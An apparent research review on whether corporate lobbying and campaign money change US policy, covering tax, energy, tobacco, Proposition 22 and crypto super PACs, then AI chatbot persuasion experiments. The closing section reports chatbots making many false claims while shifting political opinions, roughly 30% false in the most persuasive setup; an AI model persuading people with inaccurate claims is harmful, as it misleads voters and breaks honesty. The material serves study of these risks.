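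Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked beyond one provision and studied all American companies that publish accounts. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a smaller share of their profits in tax the next year. A 1% increase in lobbying went with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This can't hold for large changes, because even at the lower figure, a company that doubled its lobbying would cut its rate by about 35 points, the whole federal rate at the time. The raw figures suggest a more believable difference, with a median rate of 21% for companies that lobby and 24% for companies that don't.

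Three percentage points off the tax rate is still worth $30 million a year to a company with profits of $1 billion, far more than most companies spend on lobbying. The lobbying also came before the lower taxes, which is some evidence that it helped. But a company planning a large investment might hire lobbyists this year and claim generous deductions next year, most of which it would have claimed without the lobbyists.

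### Contested legislation

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to estimate how much lobbying changes the chance that Congress enacts a proposal. She collected every energy policy, enacted or not, in the bills of 2007 and 2008, apart from annual spending bills, and found 538 policies in 445 bills.

She counted policies rather than bills, because the same clause can appear in several bills. A bill to promote domestic energy failed, but its tax credit for solar power became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout. Only 5 of the 445 bills became law, compared with 45 of the 538 policies. Anyone who counted only bills would have recorded the solar lobby's success as a defeat. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because a clause on AI can pass in a defence or budget bill after its original bill has failed.

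Kang had to infer how much companies spent on each policy, since their reports give only totals. She grouped the 42 largest spenders into coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy, and assumed that each group put money into a policy until an extra dollar would bring back less than a dollar. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.42. Yet the groups earned average returns of 137% to 152%.

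Lobbying could have a small effect on enactment and still bring high returns because the policies were so valuable. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal group, which spent about $292,000 on each one it lobbied on. An increase of 0.09 percentage points in the chance of gaining $802 million is worth about $720,000, roughly two and a half times the cost. For the major oil companies, Kang's summary of the research, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns* (2015), puts the value of all the policies at over $400 billion and the companies' lobbying spending at $160 million.

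The positive returns follow partly from Kang's method, which assumes that companies spend only when it pays and so could hardly show an average loss. The estimated policy values look about right. The model put the average value of a renewable-energy policy to the renewable group at $770 million, close to the $736 million average for the 27 energy policies that specified an amount of government spending.

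Kang's estimates also cover only policies already in a bill, so they miss any lobbying to get policies in or keep them out. She points out that the results therefore do not show what would happen if Congress banned lobbying. Her model also leaves out environmental groups, which were often on the other side.

In a larger project, researchers studied whether the richer side wins, using 98 randomly drawn federal policy issues, interviews with more than 300 people and data on over 1,200 organisations. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that businesses and trade associations spent about $1 million each on lobbying, over five times as much as citizens' groups. But the correlation between an organisation's resources and whether it got what it wanted was close to zero on most measures and below 0.10 on all of them. When the researchers compared opposing sides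 on the same issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time.

Differences in resources often cancelled out because rich and poor organisations worked together. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, whose members paid high long-distance bills. Nobody organised against the repeal, and the House passed it with only two votes against, but it failed because the Senate ran out of time and the budget surplus then disappeared. In another case, banks repeatedly lost to credit unions, small non-profit lenders that had far less money but that nobody wanted to tax.

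The study by Leech and her co-authors is good evidence that money does not dominate lobbying, but it does not show that money is useless. They expected the richer side to win at least 60% of the time if money bought influence, but at most 65 issues remained after they removed those with no real contest. A side with a 60% chance of winning each contest would still win 56% or less of 65 contests about one time in four. The data therefore rule out an 80% win rate, but on some measures they do not rule out a modest advantage.

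### Blocking laws and passing them

Laws are easier to stop than to pass. If a bill has to get through five stages, including committees, floor votes and the president's signature, and has a 70% chance at each, its overall chance is about 17%. A supporter who guarantees success at one stage raises this to 24%, while an opponent who guarantees failure at one stage reduces it to zero. Opponents can also just warn of possible unforeseen effects, whereas supporters have to persuade busy legislators to care about the bill.

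*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed lobbying campaigns on 98 issues and found that 60% failed to change policy. The Progressive Policy Institute points out that the study covered only four years, and that more policies had changed after four years than after two. A company that can afford to keep lobbying for ten years may therefore do much better than the book suggests.

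Kang also estimates that lobbying against a policy has more effect than lobbying for it. One group spending $3 million in favour of a policy that otherwise had no chance would raise its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points, while spending the same amount against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass would lower its chance by 1.2 percentage points. However, the range of uncertainty around the second estimate includes zero, and the difference may disappear under another assumption about how money affects a policy's chances.

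A 2019 paper by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying reduced the 2009 American climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The bill, which would have capped greenhouse-gas emissions, passed the House but never reached a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode worked out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill by looking at how share prices moved with its odds of passing. Lobbying by the expected losers was more effective than lobbying by the expected winners, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

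This effect is more than 200 times as large as Kang's average. Lobbyists have more room to change the outcome of a landmark bill with a real chance of passing than of hundreds of small proposals, most of which will fail anyway. Both figures depend on a model that converts spending into probabilities, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

In AI policy, the advantage of blocking legislation sometimes goes to the industry's opponents. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, and its opponents can stop that at any stage of the process. In state legislatures, the companies have the advantage because they are the ones trying to block bills.

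### Contributions, access and connections

A company can also try to gain by helping friendly politicians win office. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies that donated to narrow winners with companies that donated to narrow losers. Chance almost decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If winners gave their donors large benefits in return, investors would bid up the first group's shares. The study found no systematic gain. The Public Affairs Council, an association whose members run corporate PACs, reports that the study covered more than 2,800 companies and that any gains were too small to detect.

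This comparison is much better than a tally of donors and favours, which cannot show what would have happened without the donations, as Jörg Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight (2017). But the comparison would miss the benefits of a weaker AI law, because every AI company would share them, including those that backed the loser. It would also miss what donors get from politicians who were never at risk of losing, and the AI networks spent most of their general-election money on safe seats.

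Investors seem to value lobbying more than campaign contributions. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* examined a 2007 American law that restricted lobbying. The paper found shares in companies that lobbied fell by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, relative to what the overall market's movements would predict. Other work found no such reaction to changes in the rules on campaign contributions. The fall suggests that investors valued lobbying, although it may partly reflect the new penalties that the law exposed these companies to.

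Contributions may instead buy access to legislators. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of a legislator's time costs about $10,000. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access in a 2016 experiment. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet a group of its local supporters, who had all donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told the visitors were donors.

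The experiment randomized which offices knew, so the difference can't be due to donors choosing friendly politicians. Few studies of money in politics can rule this out. But the experiment ended at the meeting, so it is evidence about contact and not about decisions.

Lobbyists also sell their contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, and the drop was larger if the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. The senator's departure did not change what the lobbyist knew about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Researchers could run the same test on AI lobbyists, using the filings those lobbyists already submit.

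None of this shows that the connection changed a law. A client might pay just to learn what a committee is planning, which is useful even if the plan stays the same.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

The economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel studied mortgage lenders in *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012). Lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage rules between 2000 and 2007 made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, and the share of their loans that they sold to investors grew faster. In areas where these lenders expanded fastest, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in 2008. The lenders that lobbied were also more likely to receive money from the government's bank bailout, and their stock prices rose more than other lenders' when it was announced.

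This pattern fits poorly with the view that lobbying mainly gives officials good information, because the companies supplying the information were taking the largest risks. But the lobbying may not have caused the risk-taking. A lender that already planned to make risky loans had more to lose from tighter rules, and so more reason to lobby. The study also doesn't identify a rule that officials would have tightened without the lobbying. Under Carpenter and Moss's test of capture, it provides good evidence of the industry's interest and some evidence of harm, but little evidence about officials' decisions.

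### Paying for doubt

The evidence on intent is unusually good for tobacco, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1954 the main American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement promising to support research into smoking and health. The internal documents, including a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo that states "Doubt is our product," show that the companies used the research largely to keep open the question of whether smoking was harmful.

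Money could also affect what scientists concluded. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The industry may have picked scientists who already doubted the danger, but an official reading the reviews would have been misled either way.

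Tobacco is also a rare case in which the counterfactual, the policy expected without lobbying, was written down. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, adopted a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. The companies lobbied Congress, which in 1965 replaced the rule with a milder warning on packs only and, for several years, barred the agency and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. This case comes close to meeting every part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The main doubt is how much legislators from tobacco-growing states would have done for their own voters without the lobbying.

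Researchers have found a similar pattern in Exxon's documents on climate change. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) compared the global warming that Exxon's scientists predicted between 1977 and 2003 with what actually happened, and judged 63% to 83% of the predictions accurate. In earlier work, Supran and Naomi Oreskes found that 80% of the company's internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the climate, but only 12% of its paid newspaper editorials did. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and accuses the researchers of selecting documents to fit the charge.

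These documents prove what a company knew, which spending records cannot do. They are weaker evidence that the campaign delayed climate policy, because many voters and legislators opposed higher fuel prices for other reasons, and governments that accepted the science also acted slowly.

Companies can also make their arguments look more independent than they are by funding other organisations. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues linked corporate donations to the comments that companies and non-profits filed on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after receiving a company's donation, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When these grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's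 comments.

The timing makes it less likely that the company merely supports groups that share its views, but does not rule this out, since a company might give to a friendly group just when a shared concern becomes urgent. An agency that discusses an argument at length may also still reject it. Officials who see a charity and a company agree may count them as two independent opinions, because grants of this kind are legal but hard to trace.

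### Why the estimates disagree

Companies choose which disputes to lobby on, and that choice can hide the effect of lobbying. Suppose a company does not lobby on half its disputes because it expects to win them easily. On the other half, lobbying raises its chance of winning from 30% to 45%. The company would then win less often when it lobbied, even though lobbying helped. Leech and her colleagues acknowledge that organisations commit more when a rival mobilises or when success looks possible. Their near-zero correlations may therefore understate the effect of money.

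The tax studies are biased in the opposite direction. The 2004 tax holiday gave a few companies large gains that accountants could measure, met little organised opposition, and passed. Under Grossman and Helpman's theory, contributors should do best when their opponents are unorganised. Energy companies faced rivals on many policies, but Kang found that where opposing groups both lobbied, they cancelled only about 20% of each other's effect. The low odds of any policy passing explain more of the difference between the tax and energy results than competition does.

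The studies also measure different outcomes. A study of votes can find no effect even while lobbyists are rewriting clauses in committee, as the legislative-subsidy theory predicts. Share prices reflect benefits that investors notice, but not small exemptions. Estimates of private gains do not measure what the public lost. *The Market for Political Influence*, an economics paper, argues that decades of research have documented the gains to companies without producing credible estimates of the cost to the economy.

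Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have revisited the 98 issues 20 years later to see whether the original winners are still ahead and whether business has gained ground. Their results may settle some of this.

### How closely AI resembles these industries

| Field | What AI policy shares with it | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Tax breaks | Technical provisions with large private gains, such as state tax exemptions for data centres | The benefit of a weaker safety law does not appear in company accounts |
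| Energy bills | Industries that want opposite things, as on copyright and chip exports | Coal and oil had lobbied for generations, and AI alliances still shift |
| Banking | Companies that understand their own risks better than officials do, during a boom | Banks already had full-time inspectors and rules to weaken |
| Tobacco | Private test results and industry-funded research | Some AI developers publicise the dangers of their own products |
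| Fossil fuels | Large investments that governments want to keep | Scientists had decades of measurements to set against the companies' claims |

The tax studies are the best guide to lobbying over narrow provisions. A tax exemption for data centres saves their owners a sum they can calculate and costs each taxpayer little. The comparison is weaker now that residents organise against data centres in a way that nobody did against the 2004 tax holiday.

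Energy is a closer comparison for broad AI bills, and banking suggests what to worry about if no bill passes. Mortgage lenders grew quickly while officials relied on them to explain products that few outsiders understood. AI developers are in a similar position, and some governments also count on them for growth. One encouraging difference is that AI developers have nothing like the years of low losses that banks could cite to reassure officials that their loans were safe.

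Tobacco is the favorite comparison of critics of AI companies and the easiest to misuse. The tobacco companies' calls for more research were dishonest because the companies already knew the answer. Nobody yet knows the answer on many AI risks, so the same request from an AI company can be sincere. An AI company would be repeating the tobacco strategy if its internal tests showed a danger while its public statements or the research it funded cast doubt on that danger. About forty years passed after the 1954 advertisement before outsiders learned that cigarette makers had done this, and they learned it only because courts made the companies hand over their files.

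## Studies of what campaign spending achieved

Campaign money can change a law by persuading enough voters to change who wins, or by worrying politicians into shifting position before anyone votes. Researchers have run many good experiments on persuasion, and most find small effects. They know much less about how often politicians give way out of fear.

### How much ads and canvassers move voters

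The usual measure is the persuasion effect, the difference in votes or attitudes between people who got a message and a control group that did not. If 52% of the people who received a candidate's leaflet support her, and 50% of the control group do, the effect is 2 percentage points. Researchers who test chatbots use the same measure.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pools 40 earlier field studies of real campaigns and adds nine new experiments with a canvassing organisation. The table gives the averages from the earlier studies, with the plausible range for each.

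| Contest and timing | Average effect (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means that a campaign persuades about one in 800 people it contacts. The average effect was also zero in the nine new experiments, in which canvassers spoke to voters at their doors. Contact early in the campaign sometimes seemed to persuade voters, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

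In one exception, the canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). A super PAC with tens of millions of dollars could afford to do the same.

Most of these studies tested mail, phone calls or visits. Only two of the late-campaign estimates for general elections concerned television, which takes a large share of campaign budgets. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign as they came out. Over 29 weeks they showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked how they would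 vote. Across 59 experiments the average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, too small to tell apart from zero. People answered right after watching, so the effect on election day was probably smaller.

The effect of watching one advertisement is weak evidence about a campaign that repeats its message for months. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign. A left-leaning non-profit spent $8.9 million on social media advertising against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020, and withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. The people it targeted saw an average of 754 advertisements over eight months. Overall turnout did not change, but it rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump.

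That experiment used official records of who voted, which don't show whom they voted for, so it can't rule out that the advertisements changed some votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned digital advertising to precincts and compared the Democratic vote share. They also found a small effect.

### Why obscure contests are easier to move

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. The researchers could not randomise who saw the advertisements, so they compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. For example, Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania vote alike, but Indiana gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown. If a candidate buys more airtime in one market, the difference between the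 counties' results is a reasonable estimate of its effect. The researchers also compared each county with its own past results, which is why the middle column gives ranges.

| Office | Gain from 100 more ads than the opponent (points) | Shift from a very large change in the ad balance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
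| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

The last column covers a shift from a very large Republican advantage in advertising to a very large Democratic one. A single advertisement helps a candidate for state treasurer more than ten times as much as it helps a presidential candidate. Sides and colleagues estimate that an extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor.

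Advertising seems to have more effect in races for lower offices, partly because voters know less about the candidates. By November nearly everyone has an opinion of the presidential candidates, so another advertisement adds little, whereas many people could not name a candidate for treasurer. Sides and colleagues analysed surveys that support this explanation. They also found no consistent effect of advertising on which party's supporters turned out, so the advertisements seem to have worked by changing minds.

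The other is the party label. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates for treasurer can still vote for her party's nominee. Candidates in a primary all have the same label, and ballot measures have none. Kalla and Broockman argue that labels matter a lot in general elections because most voters now agree with their party on the issues they care about, so information about a candidate rarely gives them a reason to vote for the other party.

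The evidence is better for ballot measures than for primaries. The plausible range for primaries includes zero, and the three largest estimates all come from one small study, which estimated the effect of a visit from the candidate at 42 points. The two most precise estimates were 0.4 and 1.4 points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found no clear difference between advertisements shown in the primary season and in the autumn. But they studied a presidential race between famous people and asked about the general election throughout, so their finding is weak evidence about a primary for an open House seat.

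Even an effect of 1 or 2 points can change the result of a primary decided by a few thousand votes. An industry that wants to influence legislation cheaply therefore has reason to spend on primaries, state offices and ballot measures. Crypto and AI super PACs have spent heavily in primaries, and ride-hailing companies have used a ballot measure.

### Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed a law, AB 5, that made many independent contractors employees, with rights to a minimum wage, overtime and sick pay. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to apply it to their drivers. The companies said they might have to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates had already written a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which would keep drivers as contractors and give them some lesser benefits.

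The companies spent about $200 million, and their opponents, mostly unions, spent about $20 million. Uber also sent drivers and passengers messages about the measure through its app. Californians approved the measure in November 2020 by 59% to 41%. The state's supreme court upheld it in 2024, and the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote.

Money should work best in a contest like this one, with no party label, a technical subject and one side outspending the other ten to one. Polls from the University of California, Berkeley, fit this account. In September, 39% of likely voters supported the measure, 36% opposed it and 25% were undecided, so most of the undecided must have voted yes. That is unusual, since people who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no.

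The measure won by about 17 points, so the spending decided the result only if it moved at least 8 or 9% of voters from no to yes. The average effect in the ballot-measure experiments was about 3 points, and the top of the plausible range was 5. Those experiments mostly tested a mailing or two or a single conversation, and a campaign that reached voters dozens of times might well have done more. Many voters also had their own reasons to vote yes, because they used these services during the pandemic and expected higher prices or longer waits if the measure failed. The companies could have measured their effect by leaving a random group of voters out of their mailings, but if they did, they have not published the result.

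Research on other ballot measures suggests that the money helped. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups were good at blocking measures but poor at passing them. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011) pointed out that supporters spend most on measures that are at risk of losing, which makes their spending look ineffective. After correcting for this, they found that spending on either side of Californian measures had a strong effect on the outcome.

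A well-funded campaign can also lose badly when its opponents are well funded too. In 2022 online betting companies spent well over $100 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised their business in California. Native American tribes that run casinos spent heavily against it, and 82% of voters rejected it.

Proposition 22 is easier to assess for capture than most lobbying because the resource, the intent and the decision are all on record, but harm to the public interest is harder to establish. If the public interest is whatever a majority votes for, it is difficult to call this capture unless the campaign misled voters about the measure. Judging the public interest by drivers' incomes could lead to a different answer.

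### Fairshake's good year and its bad one

The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. It has spent on candidates of both parties, and its advertisements rarely mention cryptocurrency, an issue that decides few people's votes.

In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the crypto industry, in the Democratic race for a Senate seat in California. She finished third. Fairshake then spent the most in Ohio, where Bernie Moreno, a Republican, beat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake took credit for the result. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026), the industry spent $40 million on the race, and Moreno won by 50.2% to 46.4%.

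Estimates by Sides and colleagues cast doubt on Fairshake's claim. The money would have had to move about 1.9% of voters from Brown to Moreno to change the winner, but even a very large change in the balance of advertising moves only about 1% in a Senate race. Trump won Ohio by 11 points that day, well ahead of Moreno. The money may have helped Moreno, but it probably did not decide the race alone.

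In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose value is tied to the dollar. The crypto industry had wanted such a law. CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* attributes its passage partly to the dozens of friendly legislators the industry had helped elect.

Fairshake's spending probably didn't get the bill through the Senate by changing who won seats. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and passed 68 to 30. Fairshake's three big Senate investments in 2024 were in the races won by Moreno and two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, whom it supported with about $10 million each. If all three had lost to opponents of the bill, it would still have had 65 votes. So if the spending made the difference, it did so mainly by changing what other senators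 were willing to support. President Trump's enthusiasm for the industry, in which his family has a business, is another possible explanation, at least for the Republican votes.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $154.5 million in 2026. Totals for the whole crypto industry range from $170 million to about $200 million. Fairshake's spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White finds that it backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 that were expected to be close, compared with the 9 expected from tossing a coin.

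About half the money went to losing candidates. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won by about four points. They spent more than in 2024, but the result swung eight points toward him. The money may have reduced his margin, but it wasn't enough to overcome a national swing to the Democrats, who took both chambers.

Fairshake did better in primaries than in general elections, as expected from the experiments. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64%, backed winners. In the four competitive general-election races that White lists, less than a fifth of the money did. The comparison is rough, because it covers only four general-election races and Republicans lost three of them in a Democratic year. Fairshake spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary,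 and millions more on her main rivals, as Fortune reported, but she won both the primary and the seat. Some candidates also gained by attacking their opponents' crypto money, so the spending can lose a candidate votes once people hear about it.

### Influence by threat

The attack on Alex Bores may have worried other legislators whether or not it moved votes in Manhattan. Such threats should work best on subjects that few voters follow. For example, a congresswoman might have an 80% chance of re-election if the crypto industry left her alone and 75% if it attacked her. If her constituents cared about stablecoins, she might win those five points back by opposing the industry. If they had never heard of stablecoins, opposing it would lose her the five points and gain her nothing.

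An interest group can also threaten many politicians with the same money. Fairshake had $193 million at the start of 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That was enough to threaten any of several hundred members of Congress with a $10 million attack, though it could have carried out only 19. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model this formally in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group can offer to support a politician and threaten to support the opponent. Much of its influence comes from the threat, which costs nothing if the politician gives in, so recorded contributions understate that influence. This is another possible answer to Tullock's question of why there is so little money in politics.

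California provides an unusually clear example of companies gaining from a ballot measure without having to persuade voters. In 2018, soft-drink companies spent about $7 million collecting signatures for a measure that would have made it much harder for cities to raise any local tax. They offered to withdraw it if the legislature banned new local taxes on sugary drinks. Legislators passed the ban just before the deadline, with several complaining openly that they were being held to ransom, and the companies withdrew the measure. Something similar may have happened in Massachusetts in 2024, when Uber and Lyft dropped a ballot measure like Proposition 22 as part of a legal settlement that raised drivers' pay and left their employment status unresolved.

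Those bargains left a public trace because a ballot measure has a text and a deadline, which a threat to back a rival candidate usually lacks. White writes that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. Brown, for example, told the New York Times during his 2026 campaign that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", a milder position than he had taken as committee chairman. He may have feared the advertising, wanted to make it less effective, or changed his mind.

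The failure of the Clarity Act is evidence that the threat of campaign spending does not always work. The bill, which would have set rules for the whole crypto market, was the industry's main goal after the stablecoin law. Senate Democrats blocked it in September 2026, two months before an election, even though Fairshake had money ready to spend. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026) reports that they objected to letting Trump profit personally from the industry. Shortly afterwards, Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown, who was not in the Senate and had not voted on the bill. A threat can fail when a party has a strong reason of its own to vote no, so fear of such spending could still sway votes that get less attention.

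The best systematic evidence comes from the states. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision struck down bans on independent election spending by corporations, which about half the states had. Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021) compared those states with the ones that had never had a ban. After the decision, the states that lost their bans adopted policies friendlier to corporations, and the difference did not appear on issues that hardly affect companies. This suggests that the freedom to spend changed policy, but it doesn't show whether companies did so by electing different legislators or by worrying those already in office.

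A researcher could estimate how the threat of campaign spending affects legislators by following the same members before and after a rival's well-publicised defeat, such as Porter's in March 2024. The study would compare members who are exposed to the threat because they face a contested primary soon with members who have little to fear because they are retiring or have just won a six-year term. Suppose that the number supporting the industry's bills rose from 10 to 16 among 30 exposed members, and from 10 to 12 among 30 safer members. The general trend would account for two of the six new supporters in the exposed group, leaving four, or 13% of that group, as the estimated effect of the threat. Repeating the comparison on unrelated bills would show whether the exposed members were simply becoming more cautious about everything.

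Votes alone would not be enough to measure what campaign spending achieved, because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Sponsorship is more revealing, since members choose freely which bills to sponsor and can withdraw their names. Public statements and the scores that industry groups give to legislators could add further evidence. These records would still leave out bills that nobody dared to write, which might be found only through confidential interviews with legislators and their staff.

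Nobody seems to have published such a study of Fairshake or of the AI networks. The 2026 results make the reverse test possible. If fear of Fairshake kept some legislators friendly to the industry, those who return to Congress should become less friendly to it now that its largest attack has failed, and the change should be greatest among those who had the most to fear. Miller and colleagues report that some Democrats are already talking about subpoenas for technology executives, but the Democrats they quote were critics of the industry before the election, so their statements aren't evidence of a change.

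## Experiments on whether AI can change political opinions

In large experiments, conversations with chatbots have changed people's political opinions, usually by more than campaign advertising does. A television advertisement is the same for everyone, and a canvasser has only a few minutes at each door, but a chatbot can answer each voter's objections for as long as the voter likes and talk to thousands of voters at once. The effect on a real election would depend mostly on how many voters were willing to talk to a chatbot.

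### How the experiments work

Most of the researchers recruit participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A participant rates how much she agrees with a statement, for example that the US minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, often on a scale from 0 to 100. She then exchanges text messages for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to change her mind, and rates the statement again. A randomly assigned control group chats about something non-political or doesn't chat at all.

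A persuasion effect of 10 points on this scale doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. If 100 people all moved from 30 to 40, the average would rise by 10 points, but they would all still disagree. Experiments that ask people how they would vote are therefore a better guide to elections.

Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is the lead author of three of the main studies. Other groups have also found persuasion effects, but their results differ from his in some details.

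### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

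Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the training done after a model is first built. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

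The researchers gave the chatbots different instructions on how to persuade. Telling a chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective than this simple instruction. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Across the conditions, each extra claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and his co-authors call the number of such claims in a conversation its information density, and think it is the main reason chatbots persuade.

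The conditions that led chatbots to make more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate. Fact-checkers and an AI system rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were false. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a chatbot that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of true ones.

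Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor making it interactive was clearly better than a generic message. This agrees with the British study on personal information but not on conversation. The British study is better evidence on conversation because it compared conversation with a non-interactive message using two different models and found a similar gain each time.

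Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the same instruction to provide information in experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, it made almost no difference on average. It helped Anthropic's Claude slightly but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Newer models may already argue with facts without being told to, which would explain why the instruction didn't help on average, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. So although persuasive chatbots tend to use many facts, telling a chatbot to use more does not reliably make it more persuasive.

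### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues describe experiments around real elections. In 2024 they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

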